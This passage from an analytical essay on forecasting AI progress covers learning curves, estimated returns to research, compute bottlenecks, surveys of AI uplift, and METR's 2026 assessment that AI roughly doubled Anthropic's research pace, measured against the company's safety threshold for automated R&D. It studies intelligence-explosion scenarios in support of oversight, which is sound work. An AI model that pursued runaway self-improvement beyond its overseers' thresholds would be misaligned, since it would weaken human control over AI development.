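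Production also responds to price, as chip sales do. Let demand rise by ε per cent for each 1% fall in price, and by z per cent a year for other reasons. The two effects feed each other, and cumulative production grows at

r = (εh + z) / (1 − εb)

In Nordhaus's example, the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, demand grows by 4% a year apart from price changes (z), and cost falls by 1% a year through exogenous technical change (h). If experience has no effect on cost, cumulative production grows by 5% a year and the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. A forecaster would conclude that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 13%, when the true effect is zero. If the true exponent is 0.25, the fitted one is 0.4.

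If we add this response to the AI example, again with ε equal to 1, production grows by 20% a year instead of 10%, because the product gets cheaper much faster. Even with exact figures for future production, the fitted law now forecasts a fall of 8% a year, while the model gives 14%, so the forecast misses nearly half of the decline.

Nordhaus used data on 34 American industries, up to 2007, to test how stable the exponent is. Only four estimates fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The median was 1.16, which would mean that cost falls by 55% with every doubling. When he added a time trend to allow for outside progress, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.009). This is a severe test, because some of these industries are as broad as retail trade, while Wright based his law on individual types of aeroplane. But it confirms that smooth historical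 data are not enough to separate b from h.

### Separating experience from time in wartime factories

Distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's law requires a period in which production rose and fell abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American military production in the Second World War.

Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended on what armies needed at the front. In their 2020 working paper, Lafond and colleagues quote an official 1943 review: the criterion for running a war "is not low costs but victory". In March 1942, the War Production Board's criteria for placing contracts began with speed of delivery and did not include price. Since many factories were running at full capacity, the government could not simply send its orders to whichever producer had become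 cheapest.

Production also stopped growing exponentially, which makes it possible to separate the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling almost continuously, although cumulative production was now growing much more slowly.

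Lafond and colleagues collected three datasets, including cost records from the National Archives. For each, they estimated how much of the change in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much with the passage of time. The exponents in the table are the estimated effects of experience, first without a time trend in the equation and then with one.

| Data | Exponent, experience only | Exponent, with time trend | Share of decline due to time |
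|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally overall. Leaving out the time trend exaggerated the effect of experience, as Nordhaus predicted, but the error was much smaller than in his 34 industries. The exponent was about a sixth too high for labour per unit and almost 80% too high for unit costs and contract prices.

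On these estimates, neither law would have given the right forecast if wartime production had grown at a different rate. Labour per unit fell by 6.6% a month while cumulative production grew by 20% a month. If cumulative production had grown only half as fast, labour per unit would have fallen by about 4.4% a month. Moore's law, which leaves out production, would have forecast 6.6%, and Wright's law, in which production explains the whole fall, would have forecast 3.3%.

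The contract prices are the weakest of the three sets. The effect of experience in that set disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the value in the table. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how many units companies had made before the war. Different assumptions often increase the share due to time, but plausible ones don't raise it above about 70%. Wartime factories also mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas chip companies constantly introduce new ones.

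The data contain no measure of research, which is their most important gap for the question of research inputs. Military research grew very fast during the war, so part of its effect probably appears in the table as experience and part as time. The war made demand for the products independent of their cost, but it did not do the same for research. The study shows that cumulative production has a real effect on cost, but that a large part of the decline has other causes. If AI speeds up research, it could change either part.

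### What extrapolation requires of past inputs

Past research inputs were only partly independent of the technology. Extrapolation can still work, because a trend can continue even when technology and research influence each other, as long as the process that produces the inputs stays the same.

A feedback loop of constant strength does not distort the forecast, because the fitted rate of 35% a year already includes its effect. The law stops holding if the loop becomes stronger or weaker, if research growth from outside the loop changes, or if the problems get harder at a different rate.

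The degree of independence also determines how far the trend bends when something changes. In the chip example, effort grew by 6.7% a year, β is about 0.19 and λ is 1. The table shows the effect of raising φ by 0.05 if outside causes explain all, half or a quarter of that growth and the rest comes from a feedback in which effort rises in proportion to A^φ. With this increase, each doubling of density raises research effort by a further 3.5%.

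| Share of effort growth from outside | Past feedback, φ | Density growth before the change | Long-run growth after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 35% a year | 47% a year |
| Half | 0.10 | 35% a year | 73% a year |
| A quarter | 0.14 | 35% a year | rises without limit |

The old trend predicts equally well in all three cases as long as the strength of the feedback stays constant. But the more of the past growth came from feedback, the smaller the increase in feedback needed to make the loop self-sustaining. So if AI strengthens the feedback, a recursive past makes the old trend more likely to break. The fact that Moore's law was always recursive is usually offered as reassurance about AI, but it is reassuring only if AI leaves the strength of the feedback unchanged.

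If outside growth halves, the long-run growth of density also halves, whatever the past feedback was. Outside growth may have slowed before AI did much research. The share of worldwide chip sales spent on research stopped rising after 2008. American companies' research spending grew by 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but that figure isn't adjusted for rising pay. If we assume graduate pay rose by 3% a year, research effort grew by a little over 4% a year. With a return to research of 5.2, long-run density growth would then be about 22% a year instead of 35%.

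A forecaster cannot use records of density and research spending to work out which row of the table describes the chip industry, because the records would look the same in all three cases. The forecaster would need an event like the wartime experiment, in which demand for chips jumped for reasons unrelated to their cost, to see whether research budgets rose too. The AI boom is only a partial substitute, because demand for AI depends on how capable the models are, which depends in turn on the chips.

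## Do the returns to research stay the same when AI supplies the effort?

Lucas's objection also applies to models that forecast progress from research effort, because economists estimated the return to research from years when people did the research. If the return changes when AI takes over, forecasts that use those estimates will be wrong even if they correctly predict how much AI labour will go into research.

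### Dividing one growth rate by another

Nobody observes λ and β directly, so economists infer the return to research from two growth rates. Taking logarithms of the research equation, g = R^λ · A^(−β), and following each term over time gives

growth rate of g = λ · (growth rate of R) − β · g

On a balanced growth path g is constant, so the left side is zero and the return, λ/β, equals g divided by the growth rate of R. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating the return and describes this method as naive but suitable for rough estimates.

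The ratio is a poor measure of the true return when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency and effort have been tripling every year, and AI then makes effort grow ninefold a year. Efficiency takes time to catch up, so it grows only fivefold in the first year and the ratio (in logarithms) is 0.73, although the true return is still 1. If λ and β are both one half, the true return is again 1, but efficiency grows only fourfold in that year and the ratio is 0.63.

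The ratio would recover if effort kept to its new pace, but not if AI kept raising that pace. In the extreme case, where all growth in effort comes from better AI and effort is proportional to A^φ, the ratio equals 1/φ, which depends only on the strength of the feedback and not on how hard the problems are. During an acceleration, 1/φ is lower than the true return, so a company that relied on it would underestimate the feedback loop while it was speeding up.

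Cunningham and colleagues think the ratio is reasonable for the past, when algorithms improved steadily, but do not expect it to hold if AI pushes research off the balanced growth path. Their list of future work includes measuring the return off that path.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt that the equation itself applies to automated research. Charles Jones wrote it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could multiply effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A value of λ estimated from teams that grew steadily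 may therefore be too high for a sudden thousandfold increase in effort.

### Estimates for software

Once AI does all the research, progress can sustain its own acceleration if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. The general condition is λφ > β, and φ equals 1 here because algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model full automation as an initial jump in the speed of progress, after which the return determines whether progress accelerates or slows.

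Most published estimates are too close to 1 to settle the question. Eth and Davidson (*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, 2025) compared efficiency gains with the growth of research inputs in several areas of AI. Tadepalli (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026) collected several of the results below and added a new one.

| Source | Software | Central estimate | Range |
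|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | – | 0.25–3.10 |
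| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Efficiency growth is uncertain enough to change the result. Eth and Davidson cite one estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubles every 8 months and another that the cost of running them halves every 3.6 months. The second estimate includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running. If research effort triples every year, a doubling time of eight months implies a return of 0.95 and one of six months implies 1.26. They also mention a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the algorithm families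 showed almost no improvement in efficiency over several decades. The table contains only software that people thought worth measuring, so it may make research look more productive than it usually is.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimate a return of 1.89 for language models when they count published papers, but 0.96 when they use OpenAI's own inputs. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With compute given two thirds of the weight, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than their threefold estimate for efficiency. The paper count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in Transformers, which came largely from computer vision. The company figures leave out academics, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true return could be higher than 0.96. Tadepalli counts only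 staff, and the estimate of 1.07 would drop to 0.80 with Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of compute and staff.

Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem. Often, no measure of effort predicts progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Research could still be useful despite this result, because efficiency and effort both tend to grow smoothly, and outside ideas can matter more than local effort. Stockfish's efficiency, for example, jumped when its developers added neural networks in 2020. But the causal models rest on a relation that the data often can't distinguish from a simple time trend.

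### Falling research productivity and runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway growth by citing evidence that ideas get harder to find. Research resembles fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because people catch the easy ones first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, and expects AI systems that improve AI to face the same difficulty.

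The research equation already represents falling productivity with a β above zero. This alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates, because that also depends on how fast research effort rises. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If β is 0.5, each doubling makes individual researchers 29% less productive, but the growth rate of efficiency rises by 41%. If β is 1.5, productivity falls by 65% and the growth rate falls by 29%. Productivity falls in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the increase in researchers outweighs that fall. Thorstad accepts part of this in a footnote, explaining that the argument concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI might supply.

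The chip data are a weak example for Thorstad's argument, because density rose so much in the same period that the return to research is about 5.2. If AI algorithms had the same return, a feedback of φ = 0.2 would be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. Corn is a better example, because its return is about 0.2 and each 1% improvement in the technology would have to raise research effort by 5% to do the same. Estimates for software lie between the two.

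Thorstad's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue while machine intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and many fast trends have levelled off. In a famous model from 1960, for example, the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. An average return of 1.2 over the past ten years is weak evidence that the return will stay above 1 through the next thousandfold improvement.

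### Whether AI and human effort add up

All of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, as does Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Tadepalli objects that this makes quality and quantity interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

A large AI workforce may also have too few chips to run the experiments that test its ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between researchers and experiments is above 1, they are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing each one better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and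 beyond some point extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 annual observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. This pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

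Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing operations. Testing an idea for a large model may require a training run nearly as large as the model's own. Frontier models grew so fast that the cost of one such run rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still shifted spending from wages towards experiments, as they would if they could not do without experiments. In this version the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

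These results have opposite implications for an acceleration driven by software alone. If compute and labour are substitutes, growth can accelerate without limit under the familiar condition, a return above 1. If they are complements, the supply of experiments limits total effort, and such acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that problems get easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant team of people would then have been enough to start an explosion.

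The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although that number is an input in the second version. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, but it changed the result completely.

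An elasticity of 1 is a compromise between the two versions. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute then accounts for two thirds of research effort, growth in labour alone brings only a third of the usual return. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting from a small experiment how a method will work in a large model. An AI that could do this well would get more useful tests out of the same chips.

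People may also remain necessary for some of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some by machines and the rest by people. With a fixed budget, making machines 1% better at their tasks speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. That share falls as machines improve, because the slow human tasks take up more of the budget.

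Suppose AI does half of the tasks, at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Half of the budget then goes to AI, and a 1% improvement in AI makes progress 0.5% faster. Once AI is 100 times as cost-effective at its tasks, only 9% of the budget goes to it, and another 1% improvement makes progress 0.09% faster. Progress is then 3.3 times as fast as with people alone, and it can never be more than four times as fast while people do the other half. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 100 times. The feedback φ therefore weakens as AI gets better at the tasks it already does and strengthens when it learns new ones. A value of φ measured in one year may be wrong the next, even if λ and β stay the same.

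Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do, and the share of tasks left to people has to shrink, both fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. The 1.07 in the table is the return for efficiency. For the human share, Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks, on which each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. The resulting return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

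Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The calculation assumes that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it applies only if Whitfill and Wu's second version is wrong.

A direct comparison of AI and human researchers would be better evidence than any of these models. Cunningham and colleagues describe one, published by METR in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem put the cost of human labour at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. On this task, the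 returns to AI effort diminished much faster than the returns to human effort, so an estimate based on human research would have overstated the returns to AI effort. The agents' results come from a single run on a small, well-studied problem, and later models may do better.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Estimates of the return also depend on how algorithmic progress is measured, and past measurements come from years when compute was growing rapidly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the paper's experiments and other published results account for a gain of less than 100-fold. For the training budgets of 2023, the paper extrapolates a gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance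 between model size and the amount of training data, and the benefits of both changes grow with compute.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. The paper's example is "mixture of experts" models, Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. When companies train them with more compute each year, their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the older LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer. If research effort triples every year, the return to research is about 0.44 with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the Transformer. The exact figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and a small error in the fitted slope grows over that range.

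This matters for a software-only acceleration, where the chips stay the same. A return estimated while compute was growing includes gains that would no longer occur. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months. The old and new models would both be Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Only the most recent improvements can look better than they are, and only slightly, because compute has had little time to grow since researchers found them.

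Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times the compute. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the company used in 2026 to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have grown 3.3-fold. To measure the gain relevant to a software-only acceleration, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 times as much compute to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold, about a quarter smaller on a log scale. More frequent comparisons would make the correction smaller.

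Even a modest correction could change the conclusion, because the estimated returns are close to the threshold. Reducing Tadepalli's 1.07 by a quarter gives 0.80. Davidson's reply also applies to measurements that companies make internally and mostly don't publish. The threefold yearly gain in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues comes from public models over about a decade. Growing compute can inflate the result most in long comparisons like this one. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the correction.

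### How expected compute directs research

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues develop their suggestion that companies looked for large-scale algorithms because compute was growing. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000, and any further improvement to the algorithms is useless without more chips. A software-only acceleration would soon stop in such a world.

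But this equation may describe the projects researchers chose rather than what is possible. A company that expects ten times as much compute in two years has good reason to develop a method that does poorly in today's models and well in much larger ones. If it expected no more chips, it would have no reason to look for such a method and could not test it at full scale. It would do better to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this "directed technical change". Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips might still be possible if research changed direction.

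Lucas's argument applies here almost unchanged. In his examples, people respond to the policy they expect, so a coefficient estimated under one policy is wrong under another. AI researchers respond to the compute growth they expect, so a return to research estimated while compute grew four- or fivefold a year may be wrong for a period when compute is constant. Adding research effort to the model does not fix this, because the return itself depends on how people expected compute to grow.

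The direction of the error is unclear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that training efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. With effort tripling every year, the return is 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing might choose the lower figure. But if the best-funded researchers were mostly working on large models, 0.37 reflects how little they tried to improve small ones, and the return could rise once they had to work on those instead. It could also stay low if there is less to discover at small scale.

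Ho and Whitfill propose testing this with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the number of researchers, or using AI labour in place of people to save money. They also propose a cheaper option, surveying managers about how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. However, a short experiment could miss the change in teams' behaviour, because a team that has few chips this month but expects many more next quarter will probably keep developing methods for large training runs.

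## How much AI research is done by AI, and have the trends bent?

Whether AI breaks a fitted law depends on how much it adds to research effort and how fast that contribution grows. By December 2026, enough internal data from OpenAI and Anthropic had become public for a first estimate. AI was already doing a good part of the routine research at both companies, and at least one measure of progress had sped up at each. It is harder to establish how much of the speedup AI caused.

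### What agents do at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on AI's share of the work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

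The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. If agents did 46% of all research labour instantly and people did the other 54% at their old speed, each researcher would get through 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as much work as before. With March's 23%, the factor would be 1.3. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over 90% of the labour. This calculation leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI, such as experiments that were too tedious to set up.

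OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to estimate the gain in research effort without surveys, using the share of research spending that goes to running AIs. These figures allow a rough version of that estimate. Over 240 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $580,000. If a researcher costs OpenAI the same amount, and experiments cost twice as much as researchers, then running AIs takes up a quarter of research spending. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would then add 4% to 8% to research effort, well below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The real share could be lower, because OpenAI can run its own models for less than list price, or higher,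 because the heaviest users pull the average above the median.

Other usage figures are weaker evidence of output. In September, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts running time, whether or not the agent achieved anything. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), similarly cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the usage figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

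### Why uplift is hard to measure

A controlled experiment would be the best way to measure uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a second experiment that August with newer tools and more developers, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their tasks without AI. They probably gained the most from it, so the experiment underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time properly when a developer ran several agents at once.

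That leaves surveys and indirect estimates, which vary widely. In a METR (2026) survey on how AI had changed people's work, the median answers were a 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in value. The speed figure probably overstates the benefit, since people may use AI to get through unimportant tasks faster. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried gives an uplift above 2, though colleagues at METR disagreed. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 some time later.

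Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold uplift as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. The essay considers the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff very unlikely by that standard. Someone who finishes a piece of code in a quarter of the time could honestly report a fourfold gain but fall far short of a fourfold uplift under this definition.

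METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a change in the pace of progress comes from inside Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining the company's internal data. They saw figures for training compute and headcount, records of AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also held about fifteen interviews, but they did not try out the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),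 METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

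That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of tasks is assumed to be distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

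A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos, a family of larger models than the earlier Opus family, scored unusually well when it appeared in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The jump therefore explains at most part of the acceleration.

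METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Its staff called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed with one another. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

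Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to take the explanation for it on trust. METR's judgement is worth more than Anthropic's own because METR is independent, but readers should still give the 80% less weight than the 1.9.

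In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. But Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of research, if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

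### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from METR's result to the speedup required. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to, then widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
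2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. With the growth of experimental compute unchanged, doubling effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Since the acceleration had been going on for several months, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

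The first step assumes that training compute used to provide between a third and a half of the growth in capability. Cunningham and colleagues use figures of a fivefold rise in compute and a threefold rise in efficiency each year, which put compute's share at about 60%. With that share, algorithms would have to improve 3.5 times as fast as before.

The second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If salaries are a third of research costs and labour is weighted accordingly, the required uplift is the cube of the speedup in algorithms, or 8 to 27 for a speedup of 2 to 3. A smaller uplift would be enough if extra labour can easily make up for scarce experiments, but if it can't, no uplift, however large, would be enough.

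Cotra does not calculate the third step, but the research equation lets us estimate its size. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year. After six months at twice the old pace, algorithms are 1.7 times as good as they would have been, so the next improvement takes 1.7 times the effort and three times the labour. This raises the required uplift from 4 to 12. At three times the old pace, the required uplift rises from 9 to about 80. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore near the bottom of the range these assumptions produce.

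Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, their estimates of the speedup from the best internal model averaged about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, for good reason. Staff were estimating the speedup in their own work, whereas Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast.

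The calculation can also start from uplift. An uplift of 2, close to several of the estimates from earlier in the year, would raise research effort by a factor of 1.4 under Cotra's second assumption, and overall progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. So either uplift is far above what most outsiders estimated a few months earlier, or something other than AI caused most of the doubling. Cotra's inference from METR's trend depends on the 80% figure, and the support for that figure is redacted.

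### Comparing the new reports with the threshold

To compare the twelvefold figure with the 15% threshold, we need to know how much capability rose over the same period. According to dprkay, METR's fitted trend for the AECI since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before then. At those rates, the index would have risen by about 39 points from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and uplift was still close to 1, to October 2026. A twelvefold uplift over 39 points is 6.5% per point, and Cotra's tenfold uplift is 6%.

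Both figures are lower than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the earlier fourfold report, and less than half the threshold. A recent surge could be hidden in the average, but the rise from fourfold to twelvefold would reach 15% per point only if it happened within about eight points, or a little over three months at the new pace. The comparison assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals one on Epoch AI's, which may not be exactly true.

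A feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration still speeds up growth. At 6.5% per point, each gain in capability produces a further gain about 0.4 times as large. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast as it would without AI's help. This is within METR's range, so the doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. The factor of 1.7 applies only if labour is the whole of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, the long-run speedup is about 1.25, and the rest of the observed speedup must come from a temporary burst or some other cause.

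### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest bend so far is in a different measure, pretraining loss. Companies first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers, to make it better at reasoning and other tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The usual unit is log-perplexity, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the words that come next.

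*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, contains OpenAI's record of this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, using their scores on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They note that under standard scaling laws each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, so one would expect a slowdown.

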